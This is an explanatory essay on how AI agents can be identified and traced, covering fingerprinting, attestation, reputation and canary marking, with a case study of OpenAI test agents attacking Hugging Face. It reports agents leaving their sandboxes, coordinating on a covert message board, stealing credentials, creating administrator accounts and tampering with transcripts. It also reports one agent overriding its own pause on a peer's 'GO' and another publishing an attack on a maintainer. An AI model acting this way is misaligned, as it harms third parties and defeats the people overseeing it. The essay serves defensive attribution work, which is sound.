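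The assistant's answer can still save the investigator time. If the assistant says it took the account number from a message that arrived at 11:20, the investigator can open the mailbox, compare the numbers, and rerun the assistant without that message.

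## What makes an agent the same agent tomorrow?

Suppose an investigator reruns Ana's assistant a week after the fraud, and this time it reads the email and still pays the right account. The rerun is good evidence that the email didn't cause the wrong payment only if the assistant still resembles the one that made it. During the week, the vendor may have updated the model, Ana may have told the assistant never to trust new bank details, and the assistant may have deleted some of its notes. Its name and key are the same, but they don't show whether any of this happened.

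### Seven candidates

An agent has several parts that could serve as its identity, and they change at different times.

| Candidate | What it picks out | What changes it | Can two agents share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Whoever can sign with it | Routine replacement, or a new key after a theft | Yes, if someone copies it |
| Account | An entry in a service's records | Closing, renaming or reassigning it | Yes, and people can share it too |
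| Model weights | A trained model | Retraining, or a switch to another model | Yes, and thousands may |
| System prompt and tools | A configured role | Any edit | Yes, every copy of a product may |
| Memory | A history of tasks and notes | Almost every task, and any deletion or tampering | Yes, after copying, until the copies diverge |
| Running instance | One execution | A restart replaces it | No |
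| Pattern of behaviour | A habitual way of working | A new task, model or context | Yes, if they run the same model and software |

Keys and accounts are easy to check, but they can stay the same while everything behind them changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. Workload identity doesn't prevent this, because it identifies the running container but not the model weights it uses.

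The weights affect behaviour, but Ana's assistant may run on the same weights as a rival firm's sales bot. Otsuka and colleagues treat two deployments of the same weights as one identity at this level, even if they behave differently. Vendors publish model cards that describe a model's training and intended use, but a card can't prove that the deployed model is the one it describes.

The system prompt is easier to identify exactly. Software can compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. Ana's new instruction about bank details would change the hash, but correcting a typo would change it just as much.

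Memory separates Ana's assistant from Ben's copy of the same product. The running instance is the most precise way to define the agent, and the right one for establishing what acted at 14:03. It can't identify the same agent tomorrow, because it has usually ended by then.

### The same notes on a new model

Companies that replace an agent's model usually load the old instructions and memory onto the new one and expect the agent to carry on as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested that expectation. They write an agent as

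A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ is the stored description of its role, memories and rules, and P is the task and prompt format. They changed M and kept the rest. If B is the share of decisions that comply with policy, the agent has drifted when

|B(new model) − B(old model)| > |B(old model) − B(old model, reloaded)|

and the difference on the left is statistically distinguishable from zero. The right-hand side measures how much the agent varies when nobody has changed anything.

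Kang and colleagues gave three open-weight models a stored state describing an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and remembers three occasions when it resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, made a decision in a scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, and then faced a challenge to that decision. A fourth model scored the answers.

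Across 5,760 runs, some swaps produced significant drift and others produced no detectable drift. Every model promised full compliance, so asking an agent whether it was still the same would always have produced a reassuring answer. The stored state made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two.

These results cover only one kind of behaviour, and the researchers wrote the memories instead of letting an agent accumulate them. But memories that an agent writes may transfer even less well. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which notes in a fixed format worked reliably after a model upgrade, while compressed notes in ordinary language raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which. A firm that replaces its assistant's model therefore has to test how the new model behaves with the existing memories.

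### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection already treats behaviour as a kind of identity. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes how a person might depart from their normal behaviour, for example by logging in from a new device or at an hour when they almost never work, and how a service might, by connecting to a program it has never called. The fraud against Ana used valid credentials and legitimate tools, and according to the paper, only a departure from normal behaviour can reveal an attack of that kind.

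To spot unusual volumes, the software can compute a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ

which measures how far today's count x lies from the average μ, in units of the usual spread σ. Suppose a script makes 40 payments every Friday on average, with a spread of 5. If a thief uses it to make 60, z is 4, and a monitor set to react at 3 raises an alarm. Now suppose Ana's assistant opens 40 emails a day on average, with a spread of 60, because one day she asks it to book a room and the next to search a year of correspondence. A thief could make it open 200 emails and z would be only about 2.7.

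Checks for new actions have the opposite problem of raising too many alarms, because an assistant's task often requires it to contact an unfamiliar website or use a tool for the first time. A model update can also suddenly change the habits of every agent that uses the model. The monitor then has to relearn what is normal, and if an attacker is active during that period, it may learn to treat the attacker's actions as normal too. If the assistant uses Ana's account, the monitor also has to learn a single pattern from the combined actions of Ana and the assistant.

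*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests ways of finding unapproved agents on company computers, describes an agent and its "behavioural twin" that run the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differs, so a rule based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither. The paper adds that an agent normally does what its user asked, with the user's rights, so the question is whether anyone authorised the tool, which its behaviour can't show.

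Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find previously unseen threats. But they described its record in cybersecurity as mixed, and said that human-written signatures for known threats had worked better. Narrow baselines may also work where broad ones fail. Ana's firm pays a fairly stable set of suppliers, so a first payment to an unfamiliar account would have stood out, whoever made it. But that baseline describes the firm's suppliers and wouldn't help anyone recognise the assistant.

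### Fingerprinting the model

Researchers have had more success in recognising which model drives an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing of 14 models as they answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's sessions that the classifier found with how often it was right when it named that model. Scores for individual models on each task ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the classifier scored 27% after 10 recorded events, 72% after 100, and 75% with the whole session.

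The fingerprint depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that carries out its actions. A classifier trained with one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought its score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Much of the signal came from timing, such as how long a model paused before acting. Random delays disrupted the classifier until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions.

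The classifier performed worse on unknown models. When the researchers left one model out of training and tested whether the classifier would flag it as unfamiliar, results were usually better than chance but far from reliable. The model that was easiest to recognise when included in training scored below chance on three of the four sets when left out. *AgentTrace* (2026), which infers the model from an agent's tool calls, likewise assumes that the model is on a known list.

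Attacking agents are recognisable too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoy services to identify them. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false model name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

Neither study's method can distinguish Ana's assistant from Ben's if both use the same product. Even a perfect fingerprint would leave the bank with every customer of that product as a suspect. A fingerprint would be more useful for checking whether a vendor has quietly replaced a model, as Ramil and colleagues propose, but a replacement that behaves similarly could pass. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which presents a method for verifying the model behind a coding agent, acknowledges that matching behaviour doesn't prove that two models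 have the same weights. It also cites work showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

### Can an agent earn a reputation?

A bank that can't predict how an unfamiliar AI assistant will behave might want to see its track record, as a buyer checks a seller's ratings. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language model agents can't support this kind of reputation system.

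They start from the two things a reputation does. It informs strangers about past conduct, and it punishes bad conduct by taking away future business. For both to work, they list eight conditions:

- The rated party persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It deals with others repeatedly.
- Both it and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour.
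- A bad reputation costs it something.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from its punishment.

One result they cite gives the condition on observation a precise form. Cooperation between strangers can last only if

q > c / b

where q is the chance of knowing another party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the one helped. If helping costs 2 and is worth 10, people must know the reputation more than 20% of the time. If someone replaces the agent behind a name, the others may know the name's reputation and still know nothing about the agent.

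Hu and colleagues describe four features of agents that undermine these conditions. An operator can replace an agent's parts separately. A prompt can change its persona. Its memory sits outside the weights, so wiping that memory also erases whatever the agent learned from being punished. And anyone with access can copy the agent or start a new one at almost no cost. The researchers compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score attaches to a name while the behaviour may change from one encounter to the next.

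An agent's reputation is easy to abuse. An operator can replace the model behind a trusted name, or abandon a name with bad ratings and start again under a new one. A third party can clone a trusted agent, modify the clone and benefit from its resemblance to the original. An agent could earn a good record within hours by making thousands of small, honest transactions, and then cheat on a large one.

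The argument about punishment is persuasive for the agent itself, but a bad rating can still hurt whoever operates it. The vendor of Ana's assistant, for example, would lose customers. Hu and colleagues explain the reputation of companies the same way, since shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. They accept that sanctions on operators work for today's services with identifiable operators. Their objection concerns long chains of delegation, where the person held responsible has little control, and agents with nobody behind them. Those cases are a reason to worry about where agents are heading, but they don't support the conclusion that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents in general.

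A track record can help predict an agent's behavior even if the agent can't suffer from a bad one, just as a car model's safety record is useful. Hu and colleagues reply that manufactured goods stay materially the same, while an operator can change an agent without telling anyone. That objection concerns undisclosed changes, which better identity systems could reveal. Their own remedy would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration and reset its reputation whenever the configuration changed, which makes sense only if the old reputation was informative.

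The evidence on drift is also less one-sided than they suggest. They rely on *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), which they say gave agents a score of zero for identifiability. But that paper describes its overall results as mixed and finds that different parts of a persona shift at different rates. Kang and colleagues found model swaps with no measurable drift. Changing part of an agent doesn't always produce a different actor, though nobody can tell which changes matter without testing.

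Identities that are easy to create are a serious problem for an open market. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation system can resist fake identities if it treats all participants alike. A bank doesn't have to do that, since it could accept only agents whose operators it has checked, or require a deposit large enough to make fake identities unprofitable. Hu and colleagues concede that deposits could work, but object that the protection would then come from the deposit rather than from reputation.

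One of their points holds even if nobody changes the configuration. Ana's assistant might have made 10,000 correct payments before it read the fraudster's email. That record would be a fair guide to how it handles ordinary mail, but not messages written to deceive it. The record could even make the fraud worse if it had led the bank to raise the assistant's payment limit.

### A record that never changes

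If no part of an agent stays fixed, an identity system can give it a permanent record. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one, called an ActorIdentity, to each person and each long-lived agent. The agent's keys, login sessions and client software can change without creating a new record. Cancelling a key may end trust in earlier logins, but the record remains. The system must keep past events tied to the identity they had when they happened, and it never gives a retired identifier to anyone else. This prevents a username like "jones" from passing to a different employee and making old logs ambiguous.

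A short-lived program doesn't need its own record if another application is already responsible for it. Ana's assistant might have its own record, but the sub-agent that ran for a minute probably wouldn't.

SoulAuth can show that today's login belongs to the same record as last month's. To rely on this, an investigator has to assume that SoulAuth's signing keys, stored data and core software are intact, and that whoever approved each change was right to treat the agent as the same one. SoulAuth doesn't show that the agent still behaves the same way. An operator could replace the model and keep the record, which is the first kind of laundering that Hu and colleagues describe.

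The first release also falls short of the design. It passed 61 checks of whether the software follows the architecture, but Wang and colleagues list nine more that it doesn't yet satisfy. Some historical events still refer to user identifiers designed for people instead of the permanent record.

### Checking the model and prompt

Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software and configuration that are running, deals with swapped parts more directly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses it for agents that work across organisations. Each agent has a key, and its own organisation issues a token listing its approved model, tools and the hash of its system prompt. The agent's host attaches a signed report of what is currently running to every request, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

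Nguyen and Husain ran simulated attacks on five models, with several wordings of each attack. The table gives the share of attempts that failed, before and after they switched on the relevant check.

| Attack | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

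The agent's key and certificate stayed valid in all three attacks, so the identity checks alone didn't detect them. Without attestation, nothing stopped the model-swap attack, because the new model performed its task normally.

These figures come from a simulation in which one program ran every organisation and compared the values directly. In a real deployment, the receiver would have to trust the agent's host to report them accurately. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could send false reports, and that their prototype doesn't use the special hardware that could make false reporting harder.

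The check also leaves out much of what influences an agent. With all the defences on, 52% of prompt injection attacks failed, compared with 51% with none. The system doesn't check memory, so an assistant with false notes would pass. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. A clean report for Ana's assistant at 14:03 would rule out a swapped model but not the influence of the fraudster's email.

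### Proof without trusting the host

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, assume that the host may be dishonest. They cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In their system, an Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to verify the output of each. The agent's identifier is the hash of that document:

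ID = Hash(document)

Switching to another model therefore produces a different identifier, whereas SoulAuth would keep the old one.

For a model that a vendor hosts, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) can use a method called Web Proofs:

1. The host and an independent notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the vendor's server, which neither can complete alone.
2. The host sends the model's input and receives its output, and the notary can't read either.
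3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, so the host can't alter it later.
4. The host reveals the relevant parts to a verifier and hides secrets such as its API key. The verifier checks the signature and whether the exchange matches the identity document.

This proves that the output came from the vendor's server in answer to a particular request. In one test with Claude Haiku 4.5, notarising a call increased its time from 1.8 seconds to 2.5. By the 32nd message, a notarised call took 6.6 seconds because each request repeats the conversation so far. That delay would be tolerable for an assistant that pays a few invoices.

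A verifier still has to trust the notary and trust the vendor to run the model it names. The host can also hide unwanted outputs, and it can present an old proof as new because the proofs don't establish when an exchange happened. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim to authenticate an agent's outputs, not to free the agent from its host's influence. Their design covers only a single agent using tools one after another, so it would need extending to include Ana's sub-agent.

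The repeated conversation could help in Ana's case. If the host kept the exchange and agreed to reveal it, the investigator would have a verified copy of what the model received, including the email. The best log entry for the payment would combine SoulAuth's lasting identifier with a hash of the configuration at 14:03. The investigator could then follow the assistant's history through its upgrades and know which version to rerun.

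## How was a real intrusion traced to its source?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder. Unlike Ana's investigator, who could start from a customer's name, it had no name at all. The intruder turned out to be several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI itself learned this only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials.

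### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had logged the intruder's commands and the credentials it touched. Staff used their own AI agents to build a timeline from this log and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. They had tried commercial models first, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

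Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. By then, the count had reached about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Few victims get such a full record, and it probably helped that the agents had passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

Hugging Face made some good guesses about the software from the log. The company noticed that the actions came from many short-lived sandboxes and that the harness seemed to come from security research. The agents were in fact taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

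Identifying the model was harder. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards reduced for testing. Hugging Face had considered two other possibilities, a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards and an open-weight model that had none. The fingerprinting methods that Pasquini and colleagues tested couldn't have identified the research model, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen it.

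The agents' motive was also hard to infer from the log, which showed an intruder collecting credentials and private data, as a thief or a spy might. The agents' transcripts, which OpenAI held, showed that they were trying to pass a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the transcripts, which still leave some room for disagreement about the motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on agents looking for answers online.

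### The alerts OpenAI already had

OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. It hosted the models, set the tasks, ran the sandboxes and kept the transcripts, so it should have had an easier job than almost anyone else trying to trace an agent. Its staff had noticed parts of the activity at least three times before the intrusion, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

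- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were meant to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. The board was on Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
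- **5 July.** Heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory out the night before. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the source of the alarm as an agent in a hacking test. Knowing this may have made the alarm seem less serious, since such an agent is supposed to hack. On 5 July, the response leaders either didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, although two other groups of staff had already come across it. They treated the incident as a server compromise and repaired the server.

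Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. That is fair, but no one at OpenAI had seen all three alerts, and this was a bigger problem than not knowing the culprit's name.

OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning. Automated monitors already checked such reasoning in much of the company's other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

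### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff traced these to an ExploitGym run too, but nothing about them pointed to Hugging Face. The agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own network, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in the intrusion.

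Investigators following up the alert found that agents had been storing attack files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems, and that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

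*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. The companies connected the victim's evidence to the vendor's records through a courtesy call, and neither had a procedure for doing so.

None of the three matches is conclusive alone:

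| What matched | What Hugging Face had | What OpenAI had | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Two that it had replaced after the intrusion | Copies in the agents' stored files | Someone else had also found them, if they were among those exposed online |
| Hostname | The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | The server itself | An outside intruder had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there |
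| Organization 1 account | Signs of the account in its investigation | Attack files that agents had stored there | Someone else was using the account, since its credential was public |

OpenAI says only that the first match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname alone would not have clearly pointed to OpenAI as the source, because a victim that finds a well-known company's server in its logs has reason to suspect that the company is another victim, and OpenAI had just written to the victim as a worried customer. The three matches together are hard to explain by coincidence, especially as OpenAI already knew that its agents had been attacking that server from the inside.

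The transcripts can rule out the remaining explanation, that an outsider was working through OpenAI's systems. In one transcript, an agent notes that it ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 17:24:54 on 11 July. Investigators can check whether Hugging Face's log for that server shows a command at that second. Because the two records come from different companies, a match would be much stronger evidence than either record alone.

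On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that Hugging Face hadn't publicly attributed the attack or said what kind of model was behind it. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Many agents behind one credential

Tracing the agents to OpenAI was easier than establishing which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its agents one shared credential for downloading packages from Artifactory, and they also used it to write on the message board. To tell them apart in a log, an investigator would need other information, such as which sandbox each request came from. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work after 5 July. But when the agents rebuilt the board on 8 July, they used requests that needed no credential, so there was no shared name to record.

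On the board, agents told each other apart by names they made up. METR counted about 1,200 agents there, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task arrived and picked a similar name. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

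Hugging Face had a worse version of the same problem. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents. An agent using these credentials could appear in the logs under many names, all belonging to account holders who had nothing to do with the intrusion. The agents also shared a credential taken from Hugging Face's own servers, and a separate test run later reused it, so actions logged under that credential could have come from many agents.

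Some of the names had never belonged to anyone. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On 19 July, agents running on another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make an administrator token. Artifactory accepted the token, which had a valid signature even though the server had not granted it.

It is also unclear which agent originated many of the actions. METR estimates that the later PHASEONE agent sent about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that led back to that agent, often through other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. It noted in its reasoning that the task didn't cover harming real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and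 the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The first agent issued the command, but the second had told it to go ahead, and OpenAI had set the task that started them both.

METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. It was also missing a small fraction of the activity, and it had too much text to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. These problems hardly affect the finding that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but they matter more for claims about what a particular agent did at a given minute.

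METR's study was independent, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could redact the report, and METR didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident. Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's side of the incident therefore comes through OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), the attorneys general of 15 US states have asked the company to preserve that evidence.

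### What outsiders found afterwards

After learning that OpenAI's agents had been loose on the internet, some people looked for other traces of them. In May, somebody had submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days to RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Security companies couldn't work out why, since the packages mostly fetched public data from British councils' websites.

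In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) reports how three researchers connected the RubyGems packages to OpenAI. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author, but anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have added those labels. The agents behind a later batch in June provided stronger evidence, because they tried to reach 49 of the same files as agents in an earlier incident. The researchers called their case circumstantial. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, but RubyGems said it still couldn't tell who had written the packages.

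In this case, the vendor confirmed a lead that came from outsiders. 凤凰网 cites people familiar with the matter who say that OpenAI's staff didn't realise the activity came from their own AI until a group of outside researchers found it. A company can have complete records of what its agents did and still not know about an intrusion if it has no reason to search them.

Other traces have been confirmed to different degrees. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts as early as May. OpenAI responded that its August report had covered the events of 13 May and that it had told Hugging Face about the related activity privately. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found a connection with the July intrusion. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) describes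 the agents on those sites as "seemingly" built by OpenAI. Outside evidence can establish little more until the vendor checks its records.

### A spy campaign and an angry blog post

In two other cases, different parties held the evidence that mattered.

| Case | What the target had | Where the best evidence was | What is publicly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A detailed log, a hostname and a staging account | OpenAI's transcripts, once Hugging Face's clues had matched | The company and the models |
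| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Traces on each target's own systems | Anthropic's customer accounts and logs | That the attackers used Claude; the link to a government is Anthropic's judgement |
| Matplotlib maintainer, early 2026 | The agent's public name, code and posts | The operator, and perhaps the companies that hosted the agent and its accounts | That someone anonymous says they ran it |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Because the attackers needed accounts to use Claude, Anthropic could see their requests against all the targets together, while each target could see only what happened on its own systems. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. This arrangement works best for attribution, because the vendor was already watching how customers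 used its model. OpenAI's agents had no customer account, and the reasoning monitors that would have caught them weren't running on internal tests.

Account records such as logins and payment methods can identify the account used in an attack, but not who ordered it. Anthropic said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published little of the evidence behind that conclusion.

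The matplotlib case involved far less damage and was harder to trace. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched, wrote and published an attack on him. Shambaugh had the agent's name, code and all its posts, but none of this identified whoever was running it.

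The operator later came forward anonymously. *Hit Agent*, a blog post written partly with AI, reproduces some of the operator's statement second-hand. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine and given it "several of its own accounts but none of mine". NIST also recommends giving agents separate accounts, but it recommends binding them to whoever operates the agent. Shambaugh could see nothing that tied these accounts to anyone, so they protected the operator's identity.

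The statement also included the line "I'm a human typing this post". A reader asked why anyone should believe that, since an agent could have written it. Posting from one of the agent's accounts wouldn't have proved it, because the agent also had access to those accounts. A payment record from the model's vendor or the company renting out the virtual machine would be much better evidence, but Shambaugh would first have to work out which company to ask.

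## Can an outsider trace an unknown agent to its operator?

Even if Scott Shambaugh had known which company to ask about MJ Rathbun's operator, that company would still have had to link the agent to one of its many sessions. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a courtesy call between two companies happened to supply that link. Chocron and colleagues propose making the link deliberately by putting recognisable material where the agent will read it, then asking model vendors which account received it.

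Suppose the email that fooled Ana's assistant came from another agent, which writes to hundreds of offices about changed bank details and answers their questions. Ana's firm has the messages, and the model's vendor has the customer's account and all of the model's inputs and outputs, but nothing connects the messages to the vendor's records.

### Marking what the agent reads

The protocol gives the job of joining the two sets of records to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The vendor checks who is asking and keeps a record of every request. Chocron and colleagues call the marks "canaries". For the fraudster's agent, the protocol would work like this:

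1. The authority lists signals that could plausibly appear in an email from an office, secretly picks a few at random and works them into a reply to the agent.
2. It notes when the agent received the reply. It then sends each participating vendor the chosen signals and a short time window around that moment, with some slack for queues and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each vendor counts how many of the signals appear in the input of every session active in that window.
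4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of them. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

The search runs inside the vendor, so the authority doesn't read other customers' conversations, and nobody has to register an agent in advance.

Replying works here because the fraudster's agent accepts mail. For an agent that takes no messages, the authority has to plant canaries where it expects the agent to go next. This is easy to predict for a price monitor that fetches the same page every hour, but harder for an intruder that chooses its next target from a broad class of companies. A trigger on the planted page or file records when something opens it. If the agent never opens it, the authority has no time window to search.

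### Exact codes and writing habits

The simplest mark is a lexical canary, a distinctive string that the vendor can find by exact matching. One example in the paper is a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a support message. One code is enough if it is long and random, because it will almost never turn up by chance in someone else's session. But ordinary processing can destroy it. Speech recognition may transcribe the code incorrectly, a web agent may summarise the page containing it, and an agent on a long task may replace old messages with shorter versions. A hostile operator can also have software reword everything before the model receives it.

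A semantic canary is content that the vendor can recognise with a classifier by its meaning, style, behaviour, function or structure, whatever the exact words. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues listed 30 writing habits. In its reply to the fraudster's agent, the authority might carry one analogy through a whole explanation, concede points and then take them back, and give the exact time of every event. Many people have one of these habits, so the authority relies on the combination.

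If K is the secret set of k signals, and F is the set of signals that the classifier finds in a session, the session matches when

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

With k = 5 and m = 3, any three of the five habits are enough for a match. There are 142,506 ways to pick five habits from 30, so a fraudster who has seen the whole list still doesn't know which ones to look for. Raising m reduces false matches, but the vendor then misses more of the sessions it should find.

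To build the list of signals, Chocron and colleagues had a language model propose candidates, then checked 500 ordinary items to see how often each one occurred. They threw out the rarest, which would look odd in a reply, and the most common, which would be weak evidence of where the reply went. They also wanted signals that carried information the agent needed, so that an operator couldn't remove them without making the agent worse at its job.

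### How well the vendor can find the session

Exact codes worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't hiding. In the conversation and hacking tests, the search found every code that reached a model, so the remaining problem was getting the code to the model. Chocron and colleagues ran marked web pages through the tools that agents use to extract text. Conventional tools kept nearly all the visible codes that the researchers report on. Language models lost more when extracting text, but each of those codes still got through over 60% of the time. Codes in file names and visible text survived better than codes in hidden parts of a page.

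They tested semantic canaries in three settings, with five signals in each marked item:

| Setting | Signals needed to match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tests | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |

A small language model wrote the twelve-message conversations, and another prompt to the same model added the writing habits. Real correspondence is messier, so the vendor might do worse on it. In the hacking tests, an agent attacked 15 practice websites. The web pages came from a public web archive, and their signals described the kind of site each page seemed to belong to, such as a photo gallery or a local business.

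The false-match rates come from samples of very different sizes. The researchers tested 180,000 unmarked conversations and about 200,000 unmarked pages, but only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, where one extra match moves the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. They also chose the classifier's sensitivity for the hacking tests after seeing the results. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones. Longer text gives a classifier more to find, so part of the gap between the last two columns may come from length instead of the canaries.

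### What rewriting does to the signals

A hostile operator can rewrite incoming text before it reaches the vendor. General rephrasing barely affected detection in web pages (the vendor found 96.2%) or hacking sessions (92.9%), but it lowered detection in conversations to 83.1%. When the researchers gave the rewriting software the full list of signals, though not the secret selection, the vendor found 93.9% of marked web pages, 71.4% of hacking sessions and 19.2% of conversations.

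Chocron and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A web page shows what kind of site it belongs to in its headings, menus and body text, so rewriting can change one sign and leave the others. A short email has fewer places to show a habit. Another, simpler reason may be that the conversation list includes habits an agent hardly needs to know about to commit invoice fraud, such as the victim's use of Latin phrases and remarks in brackets. Those signals don't meet the researchers' own condition that removing them should hurt the agent's performance.

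The rewriting still did damage. In conversations with nine signals, it made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which is a serious problem for an agent that handles payees and account numbers. In the hacking tests, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% with six signals and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five signals it rose from 21% to 25%, but that increase is probably noise because the comparison used only 28 sessions.

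These losses come from different settings from the ones that produced the 19.2%, so they don't show what an operator would give up to get that drop. The rewriting also used small models, and a better model might lose fewer names and numbers.

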